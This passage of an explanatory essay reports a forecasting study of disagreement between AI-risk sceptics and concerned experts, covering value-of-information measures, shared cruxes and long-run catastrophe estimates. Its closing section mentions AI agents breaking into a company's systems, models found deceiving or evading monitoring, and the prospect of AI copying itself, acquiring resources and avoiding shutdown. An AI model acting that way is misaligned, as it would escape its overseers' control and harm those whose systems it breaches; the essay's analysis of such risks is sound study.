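This must hold for anyone whose forecasts are consistent. If the participant expected to end up at 20% on average, they would already have a reason to lower their estimate. The rule also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% contributes the whole 0.1% by itself.

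Since the average change is always zero, the usefulness of a question has to depend on how far the answer would move the estimate in either direction. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the value of information. They measure it on a logarithmic scale, so that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a rise from 15% to 18%. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

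which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 0.5. Let *u* be the present estimate, *c* the chance of a "yes", and *u*₁ and *u*₀ the estimates after a "yes" and a "no". The value of information is the expected fall in uncertainty:

H(*u*) − [*c*H(*u*₁) + (1 − *c*)H(*u*₀)].

In the example, with logarithms to base 10, uncertainty is 0.244 now and would average 0.232 after the answer, a reduction of about 5%. Only a question whose answer showed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen could remove all of the uncertainty.

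This example is typical of the best the study found for individuals. The median reduction in uncertainty from each person's most informative question was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics, though the sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their estimates closer together. The value of discrimination measures how much closer the estimates should be, on average, once both people know the answer. It is negative if the estimates should end up further apart.

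In an ideal case, the whole disagreement is about the crux. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will agree almost completely, whether or not the growth has happened.

The study found nothing like this. Its best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 pairs, this question, in one of two versions, reduced the disagreement more than any other. Their main example was the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic and a concerned participant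 with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Risk now | Chance of a "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap between the two, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, while a "no" would narrow it. The researchers weighted the two cases using about a 22% chance of a "yes", a compromise between Blake's and Yael's estimates. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On their own logarithmic measure, the answer removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into a fall of 1.2 points.

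Even this small convergence depends on using the compromise figure. If we use Yael's 31.5% instead, her average estimate after the answer is still 22.9%, so she should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. If we use Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. Blake should therefore expect Yael to become less worried, but Yael has no reason to expect this. All of the expected convergence comes from their disagreement about what the evaluators will find.

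### What each group would learn from

The table gives each group's median answers to several of the questions. Each figure in a row is a separate median, so the figures need not average out as one person's answers would.

| Question for 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if "yes", if "no" | Sceptics' risk if "yes", if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
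| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
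| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. But whether alignment researchers will become much less worried is the most divisive question in the study, because the median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if they did. For the pair the researchers use as an example, learning the answer should widen a 30-point gap to about 33 points.

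Some much-discussed events would barely change either group's estimate of the risk. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving a famous mathematical problem than the concerned group did, but neither group would revise its estimate much if it happened. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all after a law requiring tests before AI systems are released, or after four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said whether they counted would depend entirely on who judged them.

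The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Participants also disagreed about whether such explosive growth would be a sign of higher risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI able to transform the economy would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others reasoned that if people were getting that much useful work out of AI, they must have learned to control it. This is close to Growiec and Prettner's assumption that explosive growth comes only from an AI that stays aligned.

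These answers are not very stable. One question was about two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Perhaps some had realised that the world would respond to the first disaster. People may also misjudge what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates because of political developments during the study.

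With only 22 people, many of the questions can't be reliably ranked against one another. The organisers also asked about each question separately, so we don't know how the gap would change if several surprising answers arrived together, as they might if a single advance in AI caused them all.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group that AI would lead to at least one of three very bad outcomes within 1,000 years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

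80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale. This is surprising agreement, but it concerns a much broader set of outcomes than extinction. Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, and most of the evidence that superforecasters are skilful comes from questions that close within two years.

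The groups placed the danger at different times. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of a very bad outcome before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the remaining 800 or so years. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. If the sceptics had put the same share of their 30% before 2100 as the concerned group did, they would have given about 27% for that period, not far below the concerned group's 35%.

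The gap between the groups widens as the outcome gets worse, and timing explains much less of their disagreement about extinction. Scaling up the sceptics' 0.12% in the same proportion raises it only to about 0.4%, compared with 20% for the concerned group.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the very bad outcomes | 35% | 7.6% | 5 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 |
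| Existential catastrophe (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

The sceptics' probabilities fall by a factor of about eight with each step down the table, while the concerned group's fall by less than half from top to bottom. So the sceptics think that most AI disasters would stop well short of killing everyone, while the concerned group thinks that a disaster this century would probably be close to total. Superforecasters and Carlsmith had much the same disagreement, over whether a serious failure would grow into a permanent defeat.

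The participants' reasons mostly concerned what goals an AI would have. Sceptics argued that an AI could have any number of goals and that few would require killing everybody. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth. Others said that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

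Concerned participants replied, in line with instrumental convergence, that an AI could wipe people out without wanting them dead. Humans drove many large mammals extinct without meaning to, and an AI's projects could do the same to us. It might also see people as a threat while they could still stop it. This answers the point about cockroaches only if the AI's projects would leave no room for people, and the sceptics doubted that anyone had shown this was likely.

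The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would gain power once it had the ability. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen. The sceptics expected AI to beat people at almost all cognitive work by 2100, about 350 years before it replaced them as the main force. They explained the gap by saying that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some participants added that being replaced as the main force in the world need not be bad for humanity.

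### How much to trust a chain of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would disappear within decades, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

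Both groups were also suspicious of long chains of events, but they applied that suspicion to different outcomes. Sceptics listed the steps that must all go wrong before everyone dies, while concerned participants listed the steps that must all go right for people to survive. One participant, under the alias Teshi, called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Carlsmith's argument has the first form and Soares's has the second.

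The sceptics distrusted theory more generally. Blake thought each step in the case for worry could be reasonable, but that "reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new, and relied more on arguments about how advanced AI would behave. The forecasts show the same contrast. Both groups saw a 5% chance of a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. Such a solution would cut the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 2%, but wouldn't change the median sceptic's.

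Distrust of theory can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the risk is 40% if the main argument for worry is sound and 0.1% if it isn't. By the formula for a possibly flawed argument, someone who gives the argument an even chance of being sound should put the risk at about 20%. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should still put the risk at about 4%. To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, they would have to give the argument a chance of about one in 2,000. Most of the sceptics must therefore also reject particular steps in the argument, or think the risk would be low even if it were sound.

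We can't tell from the study where these habits of thought come from. The sceptics were mostly known for forecasting and the concerned participants for studying AI, so their training or the way the organisers recruited them could explain the difference. The organisers noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and wondered whether personality played a part, but they didn't measure it.

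### The dangerous-capabilities question at the end of 2026

The sceptics said that they would respond to demonstrations more than to theory, so the question about dangerous capabilities is a good place to look for movement. For the answer to be "yes", METR or a project with similar objectives must conclude by December 31, 2030 that state-of-the-art models can do three things:

1. devise effective strategies for copying themselves autonomously;
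2. acquire resources effectively;
3. avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild".

The answer can't be "no" until the deadline passes at the end of 2030. An incident alone can't make it "yes", because an evaluator has to reach a conclusion about all three abilities.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. An agent that can break into other people's computers may be able to use them as a resource. But a successful break-in doesn't show that an agent can copy itself or survive an attempt to switch it off.

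Evaluators have tested other parts of the question. Apollo Research found deception in leading models, and Huang and colleagues measured models' ability to evade monitoring. Either could help a model avoid being switched off. But both results come from controlled tests, and neither shows that models have all three abilities in the wild. That would be hard to show while safety evaluations have the gaps that Bouke found.

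The wording of the third ability is also ambiguous. It could mean that several copies of a small model restart one another on rented computers, or that a large model hides on someone else's secure machines, which would be much harder. A person who already expects dangerous AI may take "yes" to mean the harder feat, while a sceptic may take it to mean the easier one. One sceptic said that a "yes" would probably not lead to disaster, because the abilities might be barely present and people would strengthen their safeguards in response. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

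The question about superforecasters is also still open. They now forecast faster AI progress, but the crux depends on the probability of extinction they give when the institute asks them again in 2030.

If evaluators report all three dangerous abilities, the participants' 2023 forecasts imply that the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The concerned group's estimate would then be 25 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, but the gap would still be 24 percentage points.
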